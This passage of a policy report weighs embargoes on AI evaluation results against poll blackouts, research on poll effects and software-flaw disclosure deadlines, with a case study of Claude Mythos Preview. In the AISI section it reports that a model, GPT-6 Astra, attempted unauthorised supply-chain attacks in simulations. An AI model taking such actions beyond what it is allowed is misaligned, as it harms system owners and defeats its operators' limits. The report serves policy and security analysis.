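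Investors can profit from this gap too. Britain has no blackout before voting day, but publishing an exit poll before voting ends is a crime punishable by up to six months in prison. Bloomberg Businessweek's *The Brexit Short* found that polling companies sold private exit polls to at least a dozen hedge funds on 23 June 2016, the day of the Brexit referendum. Some funds received data while people were still voting. The investigation relied largely on anonymous interviews, because most of those involved had signed confidentiality agreements.

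The law defines publishing as making a poll available to the public or "any section of the public". The polling company YouGov took legal advice and decided that a single hedge fund was not a section of the public but several funds buying the same poll might be. Survation, another pollster, sold its exit poll to several clients. Nobody has tested the definition in court.

Survation's poll correctly showed a win for Leave, so its clients could bet on a fall in the pound before the official results. YouGov's data wrongly showed a win for Remain, yet its client also did very well, according to three of Bloomberg's sources. The client had paid roughly $1 million for a private poll, and YouGov had given Sky News a separate one for free. Because both pointed to Remain, the client could guess what Sky would announce at 10 pm and how traders would react. The pound rose to a six-month high that night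 before it crashed. YouGov's founder, Stephan Shakespeare, said the company had never meant to help a client predict the public poll, and that the client didn't know what Sky's poll would show.

A result can therefore be valuable to a trader even if it is wrong, as long as other people will soon believe it. The advantage doesn't need to last long. Before the 2014 Scottish independence referendum, traders offered YouGov several times what newspapers had paid for its polls to see the next one 30 to 60 minutes early, but YouGov refused.

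An AI evaluation could create the same opportunity. If a tester knew that a report due on Thursday would show a large jump in hacking ability, they could buy shares in security companies on Wednesday. Even a short embargo allows this, but a longer one gives more people time to learn the result and trade on it. Publishing a result as soon as it is ready reduces the opportunity.

### The sealed room for American exit polls

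The big American television networks and the Associated Press shared the cost of exit polls through a consortium, the National Election Pool. Its members agreed not to reveal who was winning until polls closed, partly from concern that early figures might discourage people from voting. But bloggers obtained partial results, which the Pew Research Center says often mean nothing by themselves. In 2004 they discussed early figures that overstated support for John Kerry, who lost.

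For the 2006 midterm elections, the consortium put its members' analysts in a windowless "quarantine room". The analysts had to give up their phones and laptops, and three polling experts monitored them, according to *Time*. At 5 pm, the analysts could send the exit poll data to their networks. The online magazine *Slate*, which had published leaked exit polls in earlier years, had none to publish that day (NYU Journalism's *No Leaks for Slate*). The consortium used a sealed room again in 2008.

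That is good evidence that the room made leaks harder, although others may have got the figures even if *Slate* didn't. *Time* expected any leaks to come after 5 pm, when the consortium could no longer control who saw the data. Even so, the room restricted access for most of the afternoon, when the samples were smallest and most misleading.

The members also had good reasons to cooperate. They were all paying for the same data, and a leak could embarrass every one of them. None lost anything to a rival by waiting, since the others had to wait too. A Belgian broadcaster in 2012, by contrast, could gain a huge French audience by publishing first.

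### When can an embargo hold?

A result is more likely to leak the more people know it and the longer they have to keep it secret. Suppose each person has a 1% chance of leaking it each month, independently of the others. With ten people, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% in the first month and 70% over a year. With 300 people, it is 95% in the first month. The 1% is only an illustration, and real leaks aren't independent, since an angry employee or a well-paid source is much more likely to talk than a contented one.

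An embargo also works only if outsiders can't get the result another way. The French authorities couldn't control Belgian websites, and Spain's law doesn't stop a newspaper from paying for a poll and publishing it abroad. An embargo is much stronger when it covers everyone who has the result, as the American networks' agreement did while their analysts were locked in.

Short secrets also leak more easily than long ones. The French result could be given in two numbers, so it fitted easily into a joke. An AI developer's employee could reveal a risk judgement in one sentence over the phone, but a full transcript of a 15-hour simulated attack is harder to copy without leaving a trace. Embargoes are therefore likely to fail first for scores and risk judgements, which usually help attackers least, and to last longer for transcripts. A prompt that defeats a model's safeguards is an exception, because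 it can be both short and dangerous.

### Britain as a foreign publisher

UK AISI can publish results that CAISI won't, as it did in its reports on OpenAI's Astra models. RTBF could publish French projections in much the same way, but it only needed someone to send it the figures. AISI needs the model itself and has no legal power to demand it (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*), so it depends on the goodwill of mostly American developers.

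That goodwill briefly failed on 1 September 2026, when Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 for a set of American organisations only and did not give it to AISI. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reports that this was the first time the company had bypassed the institute before releasing a model. AISI couldn't buy access as an ordinary customer because Anthropic wasn't selling the model to the public. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to expand access to more domestic and international partners.

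On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, headed by Sean Cairncross, who reportedly helped direct CAISI's halt in June. Stan (2026) writes in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that a British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg the next day.

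A senior American official told Politico that the aim was to secure US systems before partners received the models, and that this was the policy for every new frontier model "because they're American companies". The aim is reasonable, since a stolen or leaked copy could do damage before American defenders were ready. But it would justify a short head start better than an open-ended one, and the press reports mention no deadline for the American tests.

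The evidence that Anthropic complied is stronger than the evidence about OpenAI. Politico reported that Anthropic appeared to have agreed so far, and AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the lack of access to Mythos 5.1. For *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) asked both companies to confirm the reports, but neither had responded by publication. AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release earlier that month.

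Despite the dispute, AISI published the findings it already had on GPT-6 Astra in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), released on 28 September, four days after Politico's report. In simulated cyber tests, the model attempted unauthorised attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. AISI did not visibly soften this finding, though an institute that feared losing access might have softened or delayed it.

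On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that the administration had reversed its decision. Developers could again give AISI models before release without coming into conflict with the White House, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. Mythos 5.1 had bypassed AISI three weeks before the first report, so the institute's access problems began earlier. A month after the reversal, AISI was testing a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra.

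If AISI loses access even briefly just before a launch, it can test the public version later, but its warning will come after attackers can use the model. It may also have to test with the safeguards on, because ordinary customers can't arrange to have them turned off. AISI ran its September and December tests of the Astra models with the cyber safeguards off.

The White House request also avoided most of the problems that a ban on publication would face. American officials have no power to stop a British institute from publishing, and trying to silence an American evaluator would raise First Amendment problems. Asking a company not to share its model requires no law and leaves the evaluator with nothing to publish. Ten other countries have set up bodies similar to AISI, but a developer that withholds a model from Britain can also withhold it from them.

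### What happens after release

Once a closed model is on sale, any customer can run simple tests on it and publish the scores, unless the terms of use forbid it. Harder tests, such as AISI's Zero Energy network, take much longer to reproduce.

Outsiders can run an open-weight model without permission or an account, and they can try to remove its safeguards. Open models are also catching up with closed ones. The AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro had roughly the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025, so secrecy about a closed model now gains less time.

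The table gives rough estimates of how long an embargo on a headline score might hold.

| Model | Who could reveal or reproduce the score | How long the embargo might hold |
|---|---|---|
| Used only inside the developer | Staff, outside testers, informed officials | Weeks or months, if few people know |
| Available to selected partners | The same people, plus the partners' staff | Weeks |
| Closed but on sale | Any customer, for tests that work with safeguards on | Days for simple tests, months for expensive ones |
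| Open-weight | Anyone with enough computing power | Days for simple tests, months for expensive ones |

The last two rows differ mainly in what outsiders can measure. A closed model's customer may learn only how often it refuses, while someone with an open model's weights can measure what the model does when it doesn't refuse.

### Early word on GPT-5.6

Information about unreleased models does get out. On 25 June 2026, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported, citing an unnamed source, that the government wanted OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 to a small set of approved partners. A source also told CNN that OpenAI and the administration viewed the model as "on par" with Anthropic's Mythos (Gold, in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*). This judgement about the model's capabilities came out before the public could use the model,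 and about two weeks after news that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing.

The source may have had permission to talk, which would make this an informal announcement rather than a leak. Either way, readers learned that GPT-5.6 was about as capable as a model famous for hacking, but not which tests supported the comparison or whether safeguards were on. That was enough to help an attacker choose a model to steal or to try on release day, but defenders needed more detail to prepare.

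Leaked evaluation results may therefore do more harm than leaked polls. Spanish voters who read a poll on an Andorran website learn some of what parties already knew. But the people most likely to look for a leaked capability judgement include those who want to misuse the model, while most defenders are waiting for an official report. If an embargo fails, the evaluator can at least correct this imbalance by publishing its caveats and its advice to defenders at once, since the part that would attract attackers is already public.

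## What effects of polls and poll bans have been measured?

Polls can change how many people vote and, less certainly, whom they vote for. There is much weaker evidence on whether banning polls improves elections. A ban helps only if voters would respond to the blocked polls, their response would do harm, and the ban would prevent that harm. The best studies measure only how voters respond.

The same distinction applies to AI evaluations. Evidence that attackers read the results wouldn't show that an embargo prevents attacks.

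### French voters who already knew the winner

Until 2005, people in France's overseas territories to the west of the mainland often knew who had won a presidential election before they voted. French broadcasters announce very accurate estimates at 8 pm Paris time, when it is early afternoon in the Caribbean and morning in French Polynesia. To end this, France moved voting in these territories from Sunday to Saturday.

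Morton, Muller and colleagues (2015), in *Exit Polls, Turnout, and Bandwagon Voting*, used the reform to estimate how early news of the result had affected turnout. They compared five western territories with four eastern ones, such as New Caledonia, where people had always voted before the mainland result came out. Between the presidential elections of 2002 and 2007, average turnout rose from 55% to 64% in the east and from 46% to 65% in the west. The eastern rise shows roughly what would have happened in the west without the reform. From the extra rise in the west, the researchers estimated that knowing the result had lowered turnout there by about 11 percentage points.

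Their other calculations, some of which used more elections or included the mainland in the comparison, gave effects of 6 to 18 points. They found no statistically significant change in parliamentary elections, which supports their explanation, because each territory chooses its own representatives in those elections and the local contest was still open when people voted. But Granzier-Nakajima, Pons and Tricaud (2021), in *The Large Effects of a Small Win*, point out that the reform began in all these territories at once, so its effect is hard to separate from that of anything else that changed there at the time.

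The evidence that voters also switched to the winner is weaker. Before the reform, each additional point in the leading candidate's mainland margin was associated with a margin about 1.2 points larger in the western territories. After the reform, each additional point was associated with a margin about 4 points smaller. Morton and colleagues interpret this as a bandwagon effect that disappeared once voters no longer knew who was winning.

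However, the later figure comes from only two elections, with two rounds each. Nicolas Sarkozy won in 2007 by a larger margin than François Hollande did in 2012, so the same pattern would appear if voters in these territories liked Hollande better. Even if the effect is real, the researchers couldn't tell whether people switched to the winner or the loser's supporters stayed home.

These voters also knew the outcome almost for certain. Broadcasters had already announced the result, and the western territories, with about 1.5% of the French electorate, could almost never change it. A poll published three days before an election leaves the outcome open, so its effect on turnout could be much smaller or even the opposite.

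### Swiss voters and close polls

In Swiss referendums, close polls seem to raise turnout. Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues (2021), in *Do Polls Affect Elections?*, studied 52 votes between 2001 and 2019. About 90% of voters in the canton of Geneva vote by mail, and officials record the envelopes that arrive each working day, so the researchers could track daily turnout before and after the release of a national poll.

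Before the release, turnout followed the same path whether the coming poll was close or not. Among people who hadn't yet voted, the share who voted on each of the next three days was about 0.4 percentage points higher if the poll was closer by one standard deviation, roughly the difference between a 61–39 split and a 55–45 split. Total turnout stayed higher until voting day, so the close poll didn't just lead people to post their ballots sooner. Newspaper advertising about the referendum also increased after a close poll, but only from the third day, too late to explain the initial rise in turnout.

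A second test covered all of Switzerland, which had no national polls of this kind before 1998. Until then, people had to guess from those around them how close a vote would be. This worked only in places that voted much like the rest of the country. In those places, turnout was 1.7 points higher when the result was one standard deviation closer, compared with 0.7 points in places that voted differently. After polls began, the increases were 2.5 and 2.7 points respectively. Polls seem to have given people in unusual places information that others could already get from their neighbours.

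Newspaper coverage strengthened the effect of polls on turnout. Across 37 votes, turnout was higher where local newspapers reported more on a close poll and lower where they reported more on a one-sided poll.

The extra voters tended to favour the trailing side, which is the opposite of a bandwagon effect. Bursztyn and colleagues estimated each municipality's support for the trailing side from its votes for the parties that backed that side. Where that support was 20 points higher, a closer poll raised turnout by about a quarter of a point more and the trailing side's vote share by 1.3 points more.

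Bursztyn and colleagues then simulated what would have happened if every poll had shown an average 61–39 split. Three referendums would have gone the other way, two on immigration and one on pension reform. They say that having no polls would have had the same effect if voters had still known which side was behind and had assumed an average gap. That is a strong assumption, because people might have sensed from the campaign that a vote was close. The simulation shows that the effect could be large enough to change results, but it doesn't measure what a ban would do.

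Other researchers had told randomly chosen voters how close an election was and found no effect on turnout. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that the voters who weren't told may have learned it from the news, so both groups knew about the same amount by voting day. That is plausible, although close polls may instead have less effect outside Switzerland. If so many voters do learn it from the news, this would also weaken a poll ban, since people who can't read a poll may still hear that the race is close.

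### Finishing first by a handful of votes

Many French local and parliamentary elections have two rounds, and everyone can see how the candidates ranked in the first before the second is held. Granzier-Nakajima and colleagues compared candidates who had finished the first round almost level in 22,557 races from 1958 to 2017. These candidates should have been about equally popular, so any large difference between them in the second round probably came from their first-round ranking.

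Finishing first rather than second raised a candidate's chance of winning the race by 5.8 percentage points, and finishing second rather than third raised it by 9.9 points. This was partly because lower-ranked candidates often withdrew. A candidate who narrowly came second was 23.5 points more likely to stay in the race than one who narrowly came third, often because allied parties agreed on who should stand down.

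Voters responded to the ranking too. Finishing first still gave a candidate a large advantage when only two candidates had qualified, even though nobody needed to unite against a third. The researchers attribute this mainly to people's desire to vote for the winner. Higher-ranked candidates didn't get more coverage in the 76,679 newspaper articles they collected, or more favourable coverage in a random subset that they read.

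The effects were similar in two-round elections in 19 other countries, at 7.6 points for first place and 15.8 for second. Granzier, Pons and Tricaud (2023) reported the same overall pattern when they published the French work as *Coordination and Bandwagon Effects*.

This is only indirect evidence about polls, because a first-round result is an official count. Polls also rank candidates, but less reliably. In a poll of 1,000 people, a candidate's 30% share has a margin of error of nearly three points, so a one-point lead may be sampling error. A headline that puts one candidate "ahead" could still influence votes. Requiring pollsters to report a range, as the French bill of 2026 proposes, would address that problem without withholding the poll from the public.

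A published ranking of AI models could have the same effect on attackers and customers, who may choose the top model even if its lead is due to chance. Evaluators can reduce this risk by reporting the uncertainty in their scores and saying when two models are effectively tied.

### When a changed vote is a better vote

Suppose that in a single-round election 40% of voters favour Anna, 35% favour Ben and 25% favour Clara, and that all of Clara's supporters prefer Ben to Anna. If everyone votes for their favourite, Anna wins. But if a poll shows Clara in third place and her supporters switch to Ben, he wins instead, and 60% of voters prefer him to Anna.

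Political scientists call this strategic voting. Lucardi, Vallejo and Feierherd (2026) argue in *Three Is a Crowd* that voters often can't coordinate this way because reliable local information about party support is rare. They treat Argentina's compulsory primaries as a very large poll that can supply this information, and use results from 135 municipalities in Buenos Aires province.

A ban would hinder such coordination, but it might also reduce bandwagon voting, which is harder to defend. Granzier-Nakajima and colleagues think that rankings can make elected leaders more representative by helping voters coordinate, but that the desire to back a winner may make them less representative. Lawmakers can't learn which of these effects is larger from a study that finds only that polls change votes.

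The effects on turnout are also mixed. The French evidence suggests that information lowers turnout when it shows that the contest is over, while the Swiss evidence suggests that it raises turnout when the contest is close. A legislature that wanted higher turnout would therefore allow close polls and ban one-sided ones, but it has to pass the law before anyone knows what the polls will show.

### Does a ban prevent the effect?

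In the Swiss study, a short ban on new polls didn't stop a poll from influencing the vote. Switzerland doesn't allow anyone to release new polls in the ten days before a vote, and pollsters usually published the last one 11 days before. Nearly all of the response in Geneva therefore came during the blackout. The ban only determined which poll would be the last and prevented a later one from confirming or correcting it.

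The French reform is better evidence that keeping information from voters can change what they do. But France did this by moving the vote to an earlier day, without newly restricting publication. Broadcasters still announced their estimates on Sunday evening, and an early leak on a Belgian website that afternoon couldn't influence people who had voted on Saturday. The nearest equivalent for AI is to delay a model's release rather than its test results.

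A post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, argues that a ban would probably have to last many weeks to be really effective, because polls often create a strong impression of the likely winner long before election day. This is an argument rather than a measurement, but the Swiss results fit it, since the higher turnout after a close poll lasted until the vote. A longer ban would further reduce the influence of polls, but it would also withhold more of the information people use to coordinate and give leaks more time to spread.

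Comparing countries with long and short bans can't easily isolate the effect of the bans, because governments that impose long bans often control pollsters in other ways. Changes within a country are more useful, such as when Greece and Ukraine shortened their bans and El Salvador extended its ban. Researchers could compare how votes for small parties changed in those countries and in similar countries that kept their rules. But there are so few elections before and after each change that a new party or a scandal could easily distort the result.

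Roy, Singh and Fournier (2021) avoided that difficulty in *The power of polls?* by randomly deciding whether participants in simulated elections could see polls, which is close to testing a ban. But a simulation is unlikely to reproduce the rumours, leaks and private polls that surround a real blackout, and those may determine whether the blackout works.

Critics often say that poll blackouts spread misinformation. Latin American Post's *Chile's Two Weeks of Silence* predicts that fake polls on WhatsApp and TikTok will fill the gap during Chile's ban. The worry is reasonable, but the article includes no count of fake polls to support it. Researchers could test the claim by counting unsourced polls on social media each day before and after a blackout begins. They would need a comparison with campaigns that have no blackout, because false claims may increase near any election.

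Bans can also make polls look less accurate than they are. If a candidate gains 0.3 points a day during a 15-day ban, a perfect poll published just before the ban will be 4.5 points off the result. A pollster who kept interviewing might have found the change but couldn't have published it. To measure whether a ban makes the polls themselves worse, researchers would have to compare the unpublished final polls with the result.

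### What the matching evidence for AI would be

For AI evaluations, researchers would need to know what attackers, defenders and rival developers do before and after a result comes out. The table lists one possible measure for each.

| Question | What to measure | Who has the data | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do attackers use the result? | Serious attempts to misuse the named model, as a share of all use | The model's developer | Journalists and curious readers also test the model |
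| Do defenders act on it? | How quickly organisations install security updates | Security companies that scan the internet | An unrelated attack may be in the news |
| Do rivals respond? | Time until other developers add similar safeguards or match the score | Developers, and partly the public record | Their work may have begun before publication |

The Belfer Center has counted company responses, and Epoch AI has figures on software vulnerabilities after the launch of Mythos, but neither source isolates the effect of publication. For example, the organisations Epoch AI studied may have been responding to the model itself.

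A developer and several evaluators could copy the Geneva design. They would use results published at least two weeks after the model's release, because a release also attracts attackers. They would compare daily misuse attempts before and after publication, separately for alarming and reassuring results. If attackers use evaluations to choose a model, attempts should rise after alarming results are published. A rise that began before publication would suggest that a leak or some other event caused it.

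The developer would have to apply the same detection method to the whole period. Otherwise it might tighten its filters after an alarming report, catch more attempts and wrongly conclude that attackers had become more active. Reviewers who didn't know the dates could separate serious attempts from idly curious ones in a sample.

This would measure the effect of the information, but not of a delay. To test a delay, evaluators could randomly assign each finished report to be published immediately or two weeks later. Researchers would then compare misuse and security updates over those two weeks. If misuse was lower while reports were on hold and defenders were no slower to act, that would be evidence for an embargo. If defenders were slower and misuse was no lower, that would be evidence against one.

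Evaluators should leave urgent warnings and fixable flaws out of such a trial, because nobody should hold back a needed warning for an experiment. They would then learn little about how to handle those results, but the trial would still cover ordinary scores and risk judgements, which make up much of what an embargo would withhold.

There may be enough reports for the trial. The Belfer Center found 449 in about three and a half years, or roughly 11 a month, though many wouldn't qualify. The trial might include 60 reports and delay half of them. If the two-week change in misuse typically varied by 40 percentage points from one report to another, the trial would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 29 points between the two groups, but would usually miss a difference of 10. The 40-point figure is a guess, which a developer could replace with one from its own records before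 the trial began.

Access to those records is a bigger problem. A developer might prefer a finding that publication increases misuse, because that would give it a respectable reason for secrecy. Independent researchers should therefore do the analysis and publish their plan in advance. Open-weight models may have no central record of use, and counts of downloads or forum posts would be a poor substitute.

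Even a well-run trial could miss the worst harm. If a published score helped one capable group choose a model for a biological attack, the group would send too few requests to noticeably change the daily total.

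## How does coordinated disclosure of software flaws handle delay?

People who find security flaws in software usually tell the maker privately and publish the details after a deadline, commonly 30 to 90 days, even if the maker hasn't fixed the flaw. In April 2026 Anthropic combined this procedure with a restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview. It announced the model's hacking ability at once but held back the details of unfixed flaws the model had found. This approach is harder to apply to an AI capability that nobody can fix.

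### From private report to publication

Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in a hospital records program on 1 March 2027 and follows the rules of Project Zero, a Google team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used software. The researcher privately sends the maker enough detail to reproduce the flaw. The maker confirms it, writes a fix and sends it to hospitals as an update. Sixty days after the report, on 30 April, the researcher publishes the technical details, even if the maker hasn't finished.

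If the maker doesn't reply, or if several companies use the same faulty code, the researcher can ask a coordinator for help. One of the oldest coordinators is CERT/CC at Carnegie Mellon University. According to CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, its staff check the report, decide whether to take the case and contact the maker. They normally plan to publish 45 days after they first try to make contact, so a maker can't delay publication by ignoring them. In the meantime, CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* lets them tell anyone they trust who can help fix the flaw, such as other software makers, outside experts and operators of critical infrastructure.

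Silvanovich (2026) announced new disclosure rules for Project Zero in *Policy and Disclosure* on 13 November 2026, and Anthropic published *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) three days later.

| Organisation | Deadline for publishing details | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Project Zero | 90 days, falling to 60 on 2 February 2027 and 30 on 3 January 2028 | Attackers already use the flaw, the details are already public, the maker asks for publication, or a rare special case |
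| CERT/CC | 45 days | Sooner if attackers use the flaw or it is especially serious, later if the fix means changing a technical standard or the core of an operating system |
| Anthropic | 90 days, but for flaws reported from 1 January 2027, 30 days if severity is high or critical and 45 days otherwise | 7 days if attackers use the flaw, 14 extra days if the maker is making progress, longer for unusually difficult fixes |

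Since 2021, Project Zero had given makers 90 days to write a fix and users another 30 days to install it. A maker that was nearly finished could get 14 extra days. Silvanovich abolished both extensions. Attackers with language models can now work out a flaw from its fix almost immediately, so keeping quiet after a fix can create "a false sense of secrecy". However, if a maker fixes a flaw on day 10, Project Zero will now publish on day 90 instead of day 40, unless the maker asks for an earlier date. This added delay will mostly disappear when the deadline falls to 30 days.

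Both organisations shortened their deadlines because AI makes it more likely that someone else will find the same flaw. If an attacker has a 5% chance of finding it each month, the risk over a 90-day wait is about 14%. If the monthly chance is 30%, the risk rises to about 66%, and shortening the wait to 30 days reduces it to 30%. These rates are only illustrations, but they show how a deadline that was sensible in 2021 could now be too long.

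Project Zero's policy ignores severity, because attackers are no less likely to find a minor flaw than a serious one. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* gives makers less time to fix the worst flaws, which makes sense because those flaws do the most damage if an attacker finds them. However, it generally defers to the maker's view of severity, so a slow maker can gain 15 days by calling a serious flaw moderate.

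Project Zero has also given early notice of flaws since July 2025. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, the team publishes the maker's name, the product, the report date and the deadline (Willis, 2025). For example, *Reporting Transparency* (Project Zero, 2025) lists a flaw in Apple's macOS Frameworks reported on 30 October 2026, with a deadline of 28 January 2027. This notice lets companies that build on the product prepare for an update. Project Zero (2019) argues that attackers learn little from such notices, since all complex software has flaws. That is less reassuring now that an attacker can use an AI model to search any listed product for flaws.

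### Why the maker doesn't choose the date

A software maker pays for the fix, while its customers suffer much of the harm if the fix is late. Arora, Telang and Xu (2008) modelled this conflict in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* and found that a maker left to itself typically releases its fix later than would be best for society. A deadline gives the maker a stronger incentive to release the fix sooner.

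Before Project Zero existed, its researchers spent more than a decade letting software vendors decide when to publish details of flaws. Many flaws took over six months to fix, and some were never fixed.

A deadline works only if makers believe it will be enforced. By July 2025, Project Zero had extended its deadlines in 10 of 2,103 cases. In one of these, it published the details of Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in the design of processors, after 216 days. With so few exceptions, a maker had little to gain from arguing that its case was special.

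An AI developer that privately learns of a dangerous result has a similar reason to wait, because the news could delay a launch or worry customers. If the evaluator has agreed to publish only once the developer is satisfied, the developer can postpone publication just by working slowly.

### Do deadlines speed up fixes?

Early academic evidence suggests that publication speeds up fixes. Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, used records from CERT/CC and the website SecurityFocus to compare when flaws became public with when vendors fixed them. Once an unfixed flaw was public, the vendor was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given moment. This measures the effect of publication itself, whereas a deadline is supposed to work through the threat of publication.

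Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) found in *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?* that, on average, public flaws with a fix attracted more attacks than secret flaws or public flaws without one. When a maker fixed a flaw that the public hadn't known about, attacks jumped and then gradually declined. The jump probably came from attackers who learned about the flaw from the fix and targeted people who hadn't installed it. A fix can therefore increase the danger for a while. AI has probably made this worse, since Silvanovich now treats zero as a reasonable estimate of the time between a fix and the first attack.

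Most of the later figures come from organisations that set deadlines, and some are less impressive than they look. Google (2015) reported that makers had met the 90-day deadline for 85% of the 154 Project Zero flaws fixed by that February. For the 73 flaws both reported and fixed since 1 October 2014, the figure was 95%. This second figure could hardly have been low, because it left out flaws that makers still hadn't fixed, and any flaw reported since mid-November had not yet reached its deadline.

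Project Zero has since published data on many more flaws. From February 2015 to July 2025, makers fixed 1,629 of 1,927 flaws within 90 days and 238 of the remaining 298 (80%) within the 14 extra days. That suggests makers time their fixes to the deadline. It also suggests a drawback of the new rules, because without the extra 14 days about 15% of all the flaws would have become public before a fix was ready, rather than 3%. However, makers might have worked faster if they had known that no extension was available.

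The Zero Day Initiative, a programme then run by HP, reached a similar conclusion from nine years of its own data. According to eWeek's *Software Flaw Disclosure Deadlines Raise Vendor-Researcher Tensions*, it found that software makers adapted quickly to deadlines, and it cut its own deadline from 180 days to 120. Microsoft objected that faster isn't always better. A rushed fix can fail to close the flaw or break something else, and counting met deadlines wouldn't reveal either problem.

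There is good evidence that deadlines speed up fixes, though makers might have become faster over those years anyway. There is less evidence on how many attacks deadlines prevent. Project Zero argues that publishing a few unfixed flaws barely helps attackers, because turning a typical report into a working attack takes a lot of skill. But AI models are rapidly acquiring that skill, and Claude Mythos Preview was a large improvement over earlier models.

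### How Anthropic disclosed Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and published its headline findings the same day. *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic also published benchmark scores and a 244-page model card. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that Anthropic had never published a model card for a model it wasn't selling to the public. AISI published its own test results soon afterwards, so the public didn't have to rely on Anthropic's account alone.

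Anthropic restricted access to the model itself. It gave access for defensive work to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It also offered up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. The partners' head start was unlikely to last long. On the day of the announcement, Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI was finalising a similar model, also for release to a small set of companies.

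Details of individual flaws followed a third schedule. Anthropic described three sets of flaws that makers had already fixed, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. For many others, it published only a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the text of the finding. Nobody can realistically recover the text from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes the text, anyone can recompute the hash and check that the company had the same details when it posted the original.

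Anthropic lists these hashes in a public ledger and reveals each finding in stages. Before Anthropic contacts the software's maker, readers see only the hash and a date. After Anthropic sends its report, they also see the finding's status, discovery date and estimated severity. They learn the software's name and the type of flaw only when the disclosure period ends.

This arrangement let the public learn about the capability months before learning about many of the flaws that demonstrated it. Anthropic noted in its May update on the project that the usual 90-day wait makes published flaws lag behind what the newest models can do. If Anthropic had kept the main finding secret until software makers had fixed everything, the warning would have come much too late.

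### How much did the head start achieve?

Finding flaws has been much faster than fixing them. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) shows that by 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws in open-source software and knew of 97 fixes. By 2 November, it had reported 5,087 flaws and knew of 629 fixes (Anthropic, 2026). Between those dates, it reported about six and a half flaws for every fix it learned of.

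The backlog may be smaller than those figures suggest, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports straight to makers without an independent check, and some may be false alarms. But outside security firms judged 94% of the 6,376 findings they reviewed to be real. The models had produced nearly 38,000 candidates in total, so many real flaws are probably still waiting for review.

Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, criticised the company for asking people to trust it when it refused to release details and almost none of the flaws had been fixed. The complaint about secrecy is only partly fair, because publishing details of unfixed flaws would have endangered users. The hashes also let outsiders check some of Anthropic's claims later, though they can't show today that a flaw is real or serious.

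Anthropic also missed its own deadlines, which outsiders could notice because the dates were public. Nearly three weeks after the dashboard's launch, VulnCheck, a security company, used the ledger to show that 10 findings had passed the 90-day deadline without publication. In November Anthropic acknowledged that some serious flaws were still unpublished more than 90 days after it had reported them, and gave the software's makers another 30 days. Publishing a large batch of unfixed flaws could do real harm, so the hesitation is understandable, but makers now have some reason to doubt the new deadline too.

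Epoch AI's June review found that the public evidence for Anthropic's headline claim about Mythos Preview was strong on exploiting flaws but weaker on finding them. At exploiting flaws, Mythos was further ahead of the trend than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. AISLE, a security start-up, claimed that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, but recognising a flaw is easier than finding one in a large program. Epoch AI thought Mythos's advantage in finding flaws was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws were serious. That could still save defenders a lot of time, since human review is a bottleneck.

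Epoch AI also concluded that if such capabilities became widely available, makers would have to fix flaws much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks. The capabilities did become widely available within months. On 14 August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, and Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company would delay releasing the weights for two weeks while it strengthened safeguards and gave selected security partners access. In late September Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that models comparable to Mythos Preview had arrived. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but they were also admitting that their company's lead had shrunk.

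Glasswing gave its partners about five months before a comparable open-weight model appeared. According to Fasano and colleagues, defenders used the programme to find more than 10,000 flaws. The extra time was useful, but too short to fix every flaw.

Access to the findings and the model also widened gradually. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* reports that financial regulators had privately pressed for wider access because the programme excluded most of them. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced that the successor model was available in the company's security product. By October, security professionals could apply for one of three levels of access. A small hospital with no security team would have benefited mainly from fixes made by others.

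### Proposals to extend the procedure to AI

O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024) proposed a similar system for dangerous capabilities in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*. A developer or outside evaluator that found evidence of such a capability would report it to a central coordinator, voluntarily or as required by law. The coordinator would pass important reports to those who could respond, mainly US government agencies and affected companies. For example, a report that a model could help design a pathogen might go to biosecurity officials before the model's release.

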